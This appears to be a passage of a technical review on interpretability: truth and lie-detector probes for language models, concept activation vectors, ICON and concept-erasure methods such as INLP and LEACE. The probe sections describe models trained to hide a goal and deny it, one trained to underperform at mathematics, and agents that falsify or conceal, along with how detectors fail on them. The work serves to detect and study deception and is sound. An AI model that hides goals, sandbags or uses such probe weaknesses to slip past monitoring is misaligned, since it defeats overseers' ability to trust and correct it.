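Negation can make a truth probe rank false statements above true ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports probes that were almost perfect on affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, their AUROC was about 0 in layers 4 to 10, and the reversal disappeared only in the middle layers.

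### Harmless falsehoods and false personas

A more demanding test uses examples that look like the concept but lack it. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) ran this test on two of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes for Llama 3.3 70B, one trained on the contrasting instructions and one on role-play. In some tests, the model completed facts sarcastically or played a game called "Wrong Answers Only". In the recital test, it played an actor repeating a student's false excuse for late homework. In others, it translated or paraphrased a lie from a fictional dialogue. All the answers counted as honest, so any answer a probe flagged was a false positive.

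The probes raised false alarms on 87 to 100 per cent of the answers in the sarcasm, wrong-answer, counterfactual and recital tests. The rates were below 36 per cent for translation, paraphrase and a visiting alien's remarks about Earth. For a medieval peasant's mistaken beliefs, the rate was 96 per cent with the role-play probe and 4 per cent with the instruction probe.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that these probes don't detect an intention to deceive, and may be responding to role-play, false content or deception as a topic. The translation result complicates the last two explanations, because the translated text also contained a lie. The rate for translation may be low because the probes' scores were averaged over the whole answer, and the sample translation ends with an ordinary comment about its tone. The sample alien answer, meanwhile, correctly names Russia as the largest country.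 What counts as a false alarm also depends on what the probe is meant to detect. Sarcasm involves no intention to deceive, but a probe for knowing falsehoods could reasonably respond to it.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, compared eight published probes on answers from models playing characters with false beliefs. They used 15 personas, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a party member from Orwell's *1984*. Three models answered each question twice, once as the persona and once as a helpful assistant, for a total of 8,916 answers. An answer counted as a lie if it contradicted what the assistant consistently said without any pressure to lie.

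At first, every false answer followed a persona prompt and every true answer followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. von Klinski and colleagues then placed both answers after the same persona prompt. They also built three tests in which truth went against another property:

- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples rewarded wrong answers, which made a false answer more probable than a true one.
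- **Persona belief.** The model played a character who privately believed something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asked for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer was "(13)" and the incorrect one "[11]".

The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for some of the published probes and for a new one:

| What the probe learned from | Own prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
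|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
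| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Some probes that looked reliable fell below chance once the prompt no longer revealed the answer. Two hardly changed, which suggests that they weren't relying on the prompt. But every published probe failed at least one of the last three tests. On compliance, the only probe above chance had scored 0.196 on the original answers, so it was already reversed.

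The new probe was trained on true and false statements and on questions the model had been told to answer incorrectly. For those questions, the true answer was unlikely and went against the instruction, so the probe's perfect scores for likelihood and compliance are unsurprising. Its 0.976 on the personas is better evidence, because it was not trained on them. However, on Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three special tests but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same persona prompt, so some other property must also mislead it.

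Whether a probe counts as correct depends on how the statements are labeled. A probe that follows the flat-earther's opinion fails to predict what the default assistant would say, but it might correctly identify what the model currently represents as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applies truth probes to role-play and acknowledges that they may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

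### Probes for particular kinds of deception

If different labels produce different probes, each kind of deception may need its own probe. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the factual sentences, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6 per cent of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7 per cent for the layer, 2.5 per cent for the sentences and 0.6 per cent for the tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0 per cent.

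Natarajan and colleagues take this as evidence that the probes detect intent rather than content, but a probe that detected role-play or obedience could show the same pattern. Changing the instructions changes what separates the two training groups, while changing the factual sentences affects both groups in the same way. In one of their examples, a prompt told the model to protect Boeing's reputation even if that meant leaving things out, and the standard probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. They suggest that the probe may have been reacting to the model telling the truth when its role called for a lie.

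They then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, forgery and concealment. The standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement, chosen on separate examples, averaged 0.721, and using the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. But they picked those specialised probes after seeing the test scores, and the best of many probes will look good partly by luck.

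Two further experiments suggest that the gain isn't all luck. When Natarajan and colleagues picked the best probe on one half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent by chance. They also generated a test set for each kind of deception. The matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases and was among the top three in 8. Specialised probes can therefore help when the auditor knows what kind of deception to expect, but several responded to many kinds. On the dataset where the standard probe had scored 0.374, the best specialised probe reached 0.697 but still ranked about three in ten pairs the wrong way round.

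A probe with a high AUROC can also miss many cases when its false alarm rate is kept acceptably low. *AgentDecept* (2026) trained separate probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation in AI agents. The falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8 per cent of cases when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2 per cent of neutral turns, and 18.9 per cent when it allowed them on 1 per cent. The agent in this test was Gemini, but the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed a record of Gemini's actions. The probe could detect signs of falsification in the record, but had no direct access to Gemini's beliefs or intentions.

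### Tests that separate a concept from its correlates

A test can separate two concepts only if it includes examples where only one of them applies. The experimenter can reverse the usual relationship between them, as in the compliance test, or hold one fixed while the other varies. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) held the wording fixed in *The Geometry of Lies*. They studied models that denied knowing the answers to hazardous questions. Some denials were honest, and others were lies about answers the models had been shown to know.

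Al Zami and colleagues' first detectors compared a model's average activations when it played deceptive characters with those when it played honest ones. One of these, built around characters who deny what they know, flagged 88 per cent of Llama's lies. It also flagged 95 per cent of the honest denials and none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge, so it was detecting denial. The researchers then kept only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. On these, their three main detectors of this kind scored 0.712 to 0.721, while the top 2.5 per cent of 1,000 randomly chosen directions in activation space scored above 0.733.

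They built another detector by inserting the same denials after questions that the model could answer and questions that nobody could. It scored 0.793 on Llama's identical replies and 0.840 on Mistral's, both clearly above the random range. It narrowly passed on Qwen and failed on Gemma, where the test had only 34 lies. The lies and the honest denials answered different questions, so the subject of the question could still explain some of the success.

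Hollinsworth and colleagues offer more encouraging evidence. They trained probes on up to 152,980 conversations from 28 sources, using equal numbers of honest and deceptive examples and controlling for length. In many conversations, a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" followed the first answer. Both honest and dishonest first answers were paired with honest and dishonest replies to this question, so an earlier lie didn't predict the label. Moustafa and colleagues had found that mixing three kinds of lie in training never gave the best result, but they used only 1,000 examples and simpler probes.

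In one test, two models denied having the same hidden goal. One had been trained to pursue it, so its denial was a lie, while the other's was true. A probe, which was a small transformer that reads several layers and tokens, separated the lies from the true denials with an AUROC of 0.995. But it might have been detecting the difference in the models' training instead, so Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared true and false denials within each of eight models. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of them, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the last. Asking each model whether it had lied, and comparing how likely it was to admit or deny it, worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe.

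The failures are hard to interpret without independent evidence of what the model believes. One model had been trained to promote a fictional company to business customers and to behave normally with free users. The probe detected 94 per cent of its false denials to business customers but only 2 per cent of the same denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model, when talking to free users, "believes" it has no hidden goal. They offer a similar explanation for the model with the lowest score, which had been trained to do badly at mathematics. They tested this explanation by putting an example of the hidden behaviour into the conversation, and the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

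## Concept activation vectors and sensitivity scores

Probe scores don't measure what the network does after the probed layer. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which measures how often a concept such as "striped" pushes an image classifier's output towards a class such as "zebra".

### From a direction to a score

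The experimenter collects images that show the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set of random images for comparison. For some concepts, Kim and colleagues needed only 30 images. The experimenter then trains a linear probe on the model's activations at one layer to tell the two sets apart. The concept activation vector (CAV), v, is the direction perpendicular to the probe's boundary, pointing towards the concept examples and scaled to length 1.

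The experimenter then takes images of the class, such as zebras, and calculates how the class score would change if each activation moved very slightly along v. If h(x) is the activation for input x, and s_k(h) is the score that the rest of the network computes for class k, the sensitivity is a directional derivative:

S(x) = lim(ε→0) [s_k(h(x) + εv) − s_k(h(x))] / ε = ∇s_k(h(x)) · v

If S(x) is positive, a small step towards the concept would raise the class score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs for which this is true:

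TCAV score = (number of class-k inputs with S(x) > 0) / (number of class-k inputs)

Fitting a CAV to any two sets of images produces a direction, even if both sets are random. Kim and colleagues therefore fit the concept's CAV many times, typically 500, with a different random set each time. They keep the concept only if a t-test shows that its average score differs from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) instead compares the concept's scores with those of directions fitted between pairs of random sets.

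Unlike probe accuracy, the derivative in TCAV measures how the model's output responds to changes along v. If the output of the later layers did not depend on v, S(x) would be zero however well the classifier separated the two sets. In two widely used image classifiers, Kim and colleagues found that stripes mattered for zebras and red for fire engines, and that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron".

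Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV on networks for which they roughly knew the right answer. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word printed on each, and varied how often the word matched the picture. A network that relied on the words should do badly on photographs without them. All four still recognised cabs well in those photographs, and TCAV gave the picture a high score for that class. For cucumbers, the networks relied on the picture to different degrees, and the TCAV scores varied accordingly. The researchers could make examples of the words alone by shuffling all the other pixels, but most concepts are harder to isolate. When they ranked images of stripes by how closely they matched a direction for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, which suggests that the direction had picked up business clothes.

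### A perfect score for an unused concept

The small network that chooses between "is" and "are" shows how this can mislead an auditor. Its activation is (h1, h2), where h1 encodes the subject's number and h2 encodes its gender, and the score for "is" is h1. Suppose an auditor tests the concept "masculine" with examples that are 75 per cent singular. Their average activation is (0.5, 2). The random comparison set contains all four kinds of subject in equal numbers, and its average activation is (0, 0).

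One common way to fit a CAV is to subtract one average from the other. The result, (0.5, 2), has the direction (1, 4)/√17. A comparison set of feminine subjects, 75 per cent of them plural, would give the same direction. The gradient of h1 is (1, 0), so the sensitivity is 1/√17, or about 0.24, on every input:

| Direction | Sensitivity of the score for "is" | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| Number, (1, 0) | 1 | 100% |
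| "Masculine" from the skewed examples, (1, 4)/√17 | 0.24 | 100% |
| Pure gender, (0, 1) | 0 | 0% |

The network never uses gender, but gender gets the same score as number.

The comparison with random sets doesn't reveal the mistake. A direction fitted between two random sets has a small h1 component, which is positive about as often as it is negative, so these directions score 100 per cent about half the time and 0 otherwise. But the surplus of singular subjects is in the concept examples, which stay the same in every run. With 100 examples in each set, a new random set would cancel the surplus less than once in a million runs, so the concept would pass the test easily. It could pass even with a tiny surplus. If 52 of the 100 masculine subjects were singular, about 62 per cent of runs would score 100 per cent, which differs significantly from one half over 500 runs. The test can show that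 a score isn't due to the choice of random images, but it can't show that the direction contains only one concept.

The TCAV score also does not show the size of an effect, because it counts only the signs of derivatives. A derivative describes only the effect of very small steps. Suppose the model's score for "is" rose with h1 but stopped rising at h1 = 0.5. Every singular subject has h1 = 1, where the derivative is zero, so the TCAV score for number would be 0 per cent, even though making the subject plural would still change the verb.

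Balanced examples would remove the surplus, but the result would still be hard to interpret. The pure gender direction scores 0 per cent, the same as a concept that always counts against the class, as Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV*. In practice the CAV is never exactly right, so the sensitivity falls slightly above or below zero. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) shows that the variance of a CAV shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. Even so, the TCAV score may not become steadier, because a tiny change in the CAV can still flip the sign of the sensitivity.

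Schnoor and colleagues replace the count with a smooth score. They average Φ(S(x)/τ(x)), where τ(x) is the standard deviation of S(x) across different samples of examples and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A sensitivity close to zero then counts as about one half. Under their assumptions, Φ(S(x)/τ(x)) is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. This measures confidence in the sign better, but the skewed direction for "masculine" would still score over 99.9 per cent with 100 examples in each set, because its surplus isn't sampling noise.

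The CAV also depends on the fitting method. A classifier that separated masculine from feminine subjects by the widest possible margin would find (0, 1), since h1 doesn't help separate them. But *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows that a classifier's weights also cancel noise from unrelated features, which can turn the CAV away from the concept. In a two-dimensional example, the class score didn't depend on the concept, yet the sensitivity along the classifier's direction varied with the direction of the noise. The sensitivity along the difference of averages was always zero. Pahde and colleagues also trained three networks to recognise artificial birds, with each class defined by a single part. The difference of averages gave scores as far as possible from 0.5 for all three, while classifiers did so for only one.

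This advantage depends on the other features being unrelated to the concept labels. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that if they are correlated, the difference of averages points towards a mixture of concepts. The paper's remedy is to take all the examples from one class. In the toy network, using only singular subjects would hold h1 fixed and give the pure gender direction. Correlated features also affect classifiers. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that classifier-based CAVs often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that only accompany the concept.

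### Layers, related concepts and positions

Nicolson and colleagues studied three properties of CAVs that can make TCAV scores misleading. They used ordinary photographs and a set of artificial images called Elements, in which every object has a shape, a colour and a texture. Its classes are combinations such as "striped triangles", so the researchers knew which concepts mattered for each class.

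An auditor usually wants to know whether a network uses a concept, but a CAV represents that concept in only one layer. If f is the computation between two layers, a concept's CAVs in those layers, v₁ and v₂, have the same effect only if f(h + v₁) = f(h) + v₂ for every activation h. Nicolson and colleagues prove that this requires f to be the sum of a linear function and one that repeats with period v₁. Networks contain steps that break this condition, such as setting negative numbers to zero, so scores from different layers can contradict each other. In one network, TCAV scores indicated that the shape "cross" counted towards the class "solid red squares" at one layer and against it at the next, although classifiers detected shapes with over 93 per cent accuracy at both.

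To see how common this was, they measured agreement as |2p − 1|, where p is the share of layers whose score is above the random baseline. The result is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.841 on Elements and 0.868 for a ResNet-50 trained on photographs. However, it was 0.5 or lower in 23 per cent of cases on Elements and 14 per cent on photographs, meaning at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

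CAVs for different concepts can also become entangled. Nicolson and colleagues trained one network on images where colour and shape were independent, and another on images where only triangles could be red. For the class "striped triangles", only stripes and triangles had high scores across several layers of the first network. In the second network, red did too. They consider this score misleading, because the second network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles. That result shows the network didn't need red, but it may still have used the colour as extra evidence, since everything red in its training images was a triangle. A more direct test would be to recolour the triangles and see whether the class score changes.

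Cosine similarity between CAVs, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, can reveal entanglement. When red and triangles always appeared together, their CAVs were nearly as similar to each other as repeated fits of the same concept. But a low similarity doesn't rule out a misleading score. In the toy network, the skewed direction for "masculine" has a similarity of only 0.24 with the number direction, and that overlap produces its entire TCAV score.

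The third property is spatial dependence. In many image networks, activations preserve the positions of things in the image, so if all the concept examples have stripes on the left, the CAV will represent stripes on the left. Nicolson and colleagues check for this by measuring the length of the part of the CAV for each position. They also used such CAVs to show that the network's response to a concept depends on where the concept appears. For the class "striped triangles on the left", CAVs for stripes and triangles on the left had high scores, while the scores of those for the right often didn't differ significantly from the scores of random CAVs.

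Nicolson and colleagues recommend fitting CAVs at several layers, checking whether related concepts are as similar as expected, and plotting how each CAV is spread across the image. They tried this on a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. The classifiers for medical concepts were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate with random comparison images, and 60 to 75 per cent accurate with images labelled as lacking the concept. An auditor who looked only for stable and plausible TCAV scores would have accepted the results, since many scores agreed across layers and irregular features counted towards cancer, as a doctor would expect. But with the labelled comparison images, CAVs for opposites, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were often more similar to each other than to any other CAV. The researchers concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful scores.

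### Assessing several concepts together

In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trace many such errors to testing one concept at a time. Their method, ICON, takes a list of labelled concepts and the outcome the network was trained to predict, and divides the variance of a layer's activations among them.

ICON first puts all activation entries and concepts on the same scale. It then uses partial least squares, a technique that finds the weighted combination of activation entries and the weighted combination of concepts with the greatest covariance. It subtracts both and repeats the search on what is left. For each combination of activations, it adds the concepts to a regression one at a time, starting with the one that has the largest weight. Each concept gets credit only for variance that the earlier ones didn't explain, so shared variance goes to the strongest concept.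 The shares add up to one:

shares of all concepts + share of the outcome + unexplained share = 1

If the four subjects in the toy network were equally frequent, ICON would attribute half the variance of the activation to gender, but none of the variance of the score for "is". For this reason, Rane and colleagues advise following each concept through the layers to the output.

One test of ICON used simulated images and a pool of 100 concepts, only 15 of which influenced the images. Error ranged from 0, for a perfect match with the true shares of variance, to 1. In two hidden layers, ICON's error was 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven alternatives, which included probes and two kinds of CAV. At the output, a standard regression measure did slightly better than ICON, with an error of 0.14 against 0.15. The comparison somewhat favours ICON, because probes and CAVs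 don't try to estimate shares of variance.

In another test, Rane and colleagues inserted a microscope-lens artefact into up to 90 per cent of the melanoma images used to train skin-cancer networks. As they raised this proportion, the artefact's share of the variance ICON could explain at the output grew from about 0 to 43 per cent. They then audited a network that had never seen the artefact, using images in which its correlation with melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON attributed less than 1 per cent to the artefact in the last two layers, while the linear probe's figure reached 12 per cent and the CAV scores stayed high. However, ICON had found the real shortcuts in images where the correlation was only 0.30. The experiment doesn't show whether ICON would still find a real shortcut if the artefact and melanoma nearly always appeared together, since it might then attribute their shared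 variance to the outcome instead.

The brain-scan experiments are more persuasive because Rane and colleagues checked ICON's results with separate tests. One network distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60 per cent accuracy, and ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex. When they trained a new network on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, its accuracy was 53.3 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

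Another network estimated people's age. Apart from age, a linear probe ranked employment status and sex highest, while ICON attributed 77 per cent of the output's variance to age and no more than 0.4 per cent to any other concept. Rane and colleagues tested eight concepts that one method or the other had ranked highly. For six of them, it was possible to remove the concept's correlation with age from the test data, and doing so didn't significantly change the network's error. In a more sensitive statistical test, the predictions depended on three of the eight concepts beyond what age and the other concepts explained. ICON had ranked those three highest after age.

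ICON's results depend on which concepts are listed. It can't identify a concept that nobody labelled, and it may attribute a missing concept's effect to a listed one. Suppose number and gender agree in 75 per cent of the data used to audit the toy network, which makes their correlation 0.5. If the auditor lists gender but leaves out both number and the correct verb, ICON attributes 25 per cent of the variance of the score for "is" to gender. If number is listed, ICON attributes none of the variance to gender.

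ICON always includes the outcome, which reduces this risk. A large unexplained share can be a sign that something is missing, but it may also mean that the network encodes a listed concept non-linearly, and ICON can't distinguish the two. The unexplained share was about 22 per cent at the output of the age network, and roughly 80 per cent or more in every hidden layer of the skin-cancer networks examined. Rane and colleagues recommend listing every concept that has labels, since longer lists didn't make ICON less accurate in their simulations. They also recommend treating each concept ICON picks out as a hypothesis to test, for example on data where the concept no longer predicts the outcome.

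## Removing a concept and watching the output

A more drastic test than TCAV's very small steps is to delete the concept from the activation and run the rest of the network. If the output gets worse, the network presumably needed the concept. If nothing changes, an explanation that named the concept looks doubtful. Both conclusions assume that the deletion removed the concept and nothing else.

The simplest deletion is a projection. If v is a probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the experimenter replaces each activation h with:

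h′ = h − (h · v)v

The new activation has no component along v, so the probe gives the same answer for every input. In the toy network, removing the gender direction (0, 1) doesn't change h1, which encodes the subject's number, so every verb stays the same. Removing the number direction (1, 0) sets h1 to zero, so the verb can no longer depend on the subject's number. The test gives the right answer for both concepts because each direction encodes exactly one of them.

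### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues developed this test for language models in *Amnesic Probing*. A concept can usually still be decoded after one projection, so they used iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The experimenter trains a linear probe, projects its directions out of the activations, and trains a new probe on what remains. The experimenter repeats this until the latest probe is at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

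Almost any change to a network's activations can harm its output. Elazar and colleagues therefore compared removing a concept's directions with removing the same number of random directions, and counted the concept as important only if removing it did more damage. In a second check, they gave the network back the correct labels for the concept and retrained its last step. If performance recovered, losing those labels could explain the damage.

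The experiment used BERT's final layer, whose activations have 768 entries. BERT had to predict words that were visible in its input, and it was right 94 per cent of the time before any concept was removed.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
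| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The rank correlation between probe accuracy and how much removing a property harmed BERT's output was close to zero, with a p-value of 0.87. That is weak evidence by itself, because with six properties a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The result for phrase boundaries is stronger evidence. Probes found them with 83 to 85 per cent accuracy, compared with about 59 per cent for guessing, but removing them did not harm the output. This result covers only the last step of the network, and BERT may have used phrase boundaries earlier.

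The kind of errors that removal causes also matters. In another experiment, Elazar and colleagues hid the words that BERT had to predict and removed information about the 12 part-of-speech tags. Accuracy fell from 82 to 17 per cent on determiners such as "the" and from 78 to 4 per cent on conjunctions, but only from 43 to 34 per cent on nouns. BERT now put words like "rotate" and "final" where "and" and "a" belonged. Such mistakes would be expected from a network without part-of-speech information, and Harding's definition of use requires this kind of evidence.

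### How much to remove

Elazar and colleagues name two goals for a removal. Completeness is how fully it removes the encoding of the target concept, and intervention selectivity is how little it changes the encoding of other concepts. Intervention selectivity is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's probe selectivity. Removing 738 of 768 directions makes high intervention selectivity hard to achieve.

*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) proves for linear regression that INLP can remove more directions than necessary. The paper's alternative, RLACE, fixes the number of directions to remove and looks for the projection that leaves the best linear probe with the largest possible error.

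LEACE solves the problem exactly. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that linear predictors can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the activations have the same mean for every label. The reason is that, under the usual convex losses, a linear predictor's average loss is at least what it would be if each activation were its label's mean. When the means are equal, the predictor has nothing to tell the labels apart. LEACE makes them equal while changing the activations as little as possible. For a concept with two values, it amounts to:

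h′ = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

Here μ is the average activation, Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and δ is the difference between the two labels' means.

The findings depend on the removal method. When Belrose and colleagues removed 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT one layer at a time, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions and INLP deleted 360. The damage was greatest at layer 11 with LEACE and at layer 6 with INLP.

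Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the original BERT tests. The table shows the percentage of words that BERT still predicted correctly, starting from 94.1:

| Property | INLP | Random, same number as INLP | LEACE | Random, same number as LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 | 4.7 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
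| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6 | 4.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the concept in two of the three cases, so those results don't show whether the model used the concept. With LEACE, removing the concept always did more damage than removing random directions. The same was true of a simpler method that projects out differences between label averages. The new results support the original conclusion that these properties matter, but suggest a much smaller effect. Removing the 12 tags causes a drop of about 4 points with LEACE, compared with 32 in the original study.

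### Concepts that survive their removal

Many experiments remove only the direction that one probe found. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) tested whether a new probe trained on the altered activations could still decode the concept. The networks had been trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested, or whether a string contains an odd number of ones. In a transformer trained on brackets, probe accuracy was 1.000 before and after the removal. In Mamba, another type of network, accuracy went from 0.987 to 0.988 on the odd-or-even task.

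Jiang explains this with an activation that holds the same label twice, h = (y, y). If the probe reads the first copy, the projection leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read the label from the second. The output collapses if the network relied on the first copy and doesn't change if it relied on the second.

Jiang concludes that neither a collapse in the output nor an unchanged output shows whether the network needed the concept. An unchanged output is the greater danger in an audit, because it could lead the auditor to reject a true explanation. A collapse at least shows that the network was using the deleted copy of the concept, if the deleted direction contained nothing else.

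Jiang's own results include such a case. Removing one direction from a pretrained Mamba model reduced its accuracy on the odd-or-even task by 0.02 per cent, but removing directions until no linear probe beat chance eliminated almost all of its accuracy. The concept was the answer the model had been trained to give, so it can't have been irrelevant.

Similarly, Jayabahu could still decode the secret bit perfectly after removing a truth probe's direction. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), removing the direction that predicted a model's preferences left 98 to 99 per cent of its choices unchanged, even though pushing activations along that direction did change its choices. Removing a random direction had a larger effect. The paper's simplest interpretation is that the information behind the choices is spread over many other directions.

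The same caution applies to the bracket-sequence experiments described earlier. Removing the directions for depth and distance had little effect, but other interventions in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* showed that these directions help determine where the model attends. The model may therefore have used some of this information.

A concept removed at one layer can also return in a later one. When Elazar and colleagues removed parts of speech from any one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their normal accuracy. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) avoids this by removing the same direction at all 80 layers of a model. In two sets of 50 completions, the number that went off track fell from 21 to 9 in the first set and from 23 to 5 in the second. When a random direction was removed instead, the numbers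 were 19 and 23, although most of the texts changed in other ways.

Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to every layer in turn, fitting each removal to activations that the earlier ones had already altered. Erasing parts of speech raised the prediction loss of LLaMA 7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. A less careful method raised it to 3.24, which would have greatly exaggerated the model's reliance on parts of speech. Even LEACE may have exaggerated it in some models. The loss of Pythia 12B rose to 3.20, worse than the 2.66 of a baseline that predicts from token frequency alone, and losing parts of speech seems unlikely to do that much harm by itself.

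### Removing the wrong thing

A probe's direction may also include features other than the concept. *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that this can happen even when the concept has its own entries in the activation and those entries alone allow perfect accuracy. A classifier trained to maximize the margin between the labels will still use another feature if that feature also separates the examples nearest the boundary.

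For example, suppose gender is faint in some of the toy network's subjects, with h2 at +1 or −1 instead of the usual +2 or −2. The faint masculine subjects are all singular and the faint feminine ones are all plural, while the other subjects occur in every combination of gender and number. The pure gender direction separates masculine from feminine perfectly, but the nearest subjects are only 1 from the boundary. Tilting the direction to (1, 2)/√5 increases that distance to 1.34, so the classifier includes number even though gender alone was already perfectly accurate.

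The skewed examples in the discussion of TCAV gave the direction (1, 4)/√17 for "masculine". If an auditor projects out this direction, the activation for "the waitresses", (−1, −2), loses its component of −9/√17, and its h1 becomes −1 + 9/17, or about −0.47. The activation for "the waiters", (−1, 2), loses a component of 7/√17, and its h1 becomes −1 − 7/17, or about −1.41.

| Subject | h1 before | h1 after |
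|---|---|---|
| the waiter | +1 | +0.47 |
| the waitress | +1 | +1.41 |
| the waiters | −1 | −1.41 |
| the waitresses | −1 | −0.47 |

The network never used gender, but removing "gender" changes all its scores. The verbs stay the same because every h1 keeps its sign. But if another part of the network added 0.6 to the score for "is", "the waitresses" would get "are" before the removal and "is" after it. The removal also makes the score depend on gender, because masculine and feminine subjects of the same number no longer have the same h1.

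In a network of realistic size, comparing the result with random directions would not reveal the mistake. In a layer with 768 entries of similar magnitude, removing a random direction would typically change h1 by a few hundredths, while removing the tilted one changes it by about half, so the auditor would still conclude that the network uses gender.

Kumar and colleagues observed this kind of error in trained networks. They trained classifiers on data in which a concept had only one value, so the classifiers could not learn to rely on it. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of words such as "nobody" and "never". Removing the concept should have had no effect, but repeated rounds of INLP reduced this classifier's accuracy to chance whenever the concept and the task were correlated in the data used for the removal.

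Stopping the removal early did not solve the problem. In a test with artificial text, the classifier's accuracy began to fall after a few rounds. By then, changing the concept in the text shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 points, more than before the removal. As in the toy network, the procedure had made the classifier depend on the concept.

A better eraser can't fully prevent this. If 75 per cent of the masculine subjects in the data are singular and 75 per cent of the feminine ones are plural, LEACE replaces h1 with h1 − h2/4, which gives −0.5 for "the waitresses" and −1.5 for "the waiters". Number helps predict gender in such data, so a method that removes everything linearly predictive of gender has to alter number too.

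He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove a general version of this for a task and a concept with two values each. If they are correlated, a complete linear removal must either destroy the linear signal for the task or leave the concept readable among inputs with the same task label. Let β be the difference between the two concept groups in their share of positive task labels. Let d be the gap between the average task scores of positive and negative inputs, and suppose it is the same in both groups. After the removal, the groups' average scores for inputs with the same task label must differ by:

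difference = −βd

In the toy example, β is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 and d is 2, so masculine subjects score 1 lower than feminine subjects of the same number. An auditor who looked only at singular subjects could still determine their gender perfectly from the score.

He and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the concept was a chest tube. About 88 per cent of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 per cent of those without one. After LEACE, the tube was still detectable among images with the same diagnosis. Their variant of LEACE instead equalizes the means within each diagnosis, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy on the task. In the toy network, it would leave h1 unchanged. However, it needs labels for the correlated feature, so an auditor must already know what to hold fixed.

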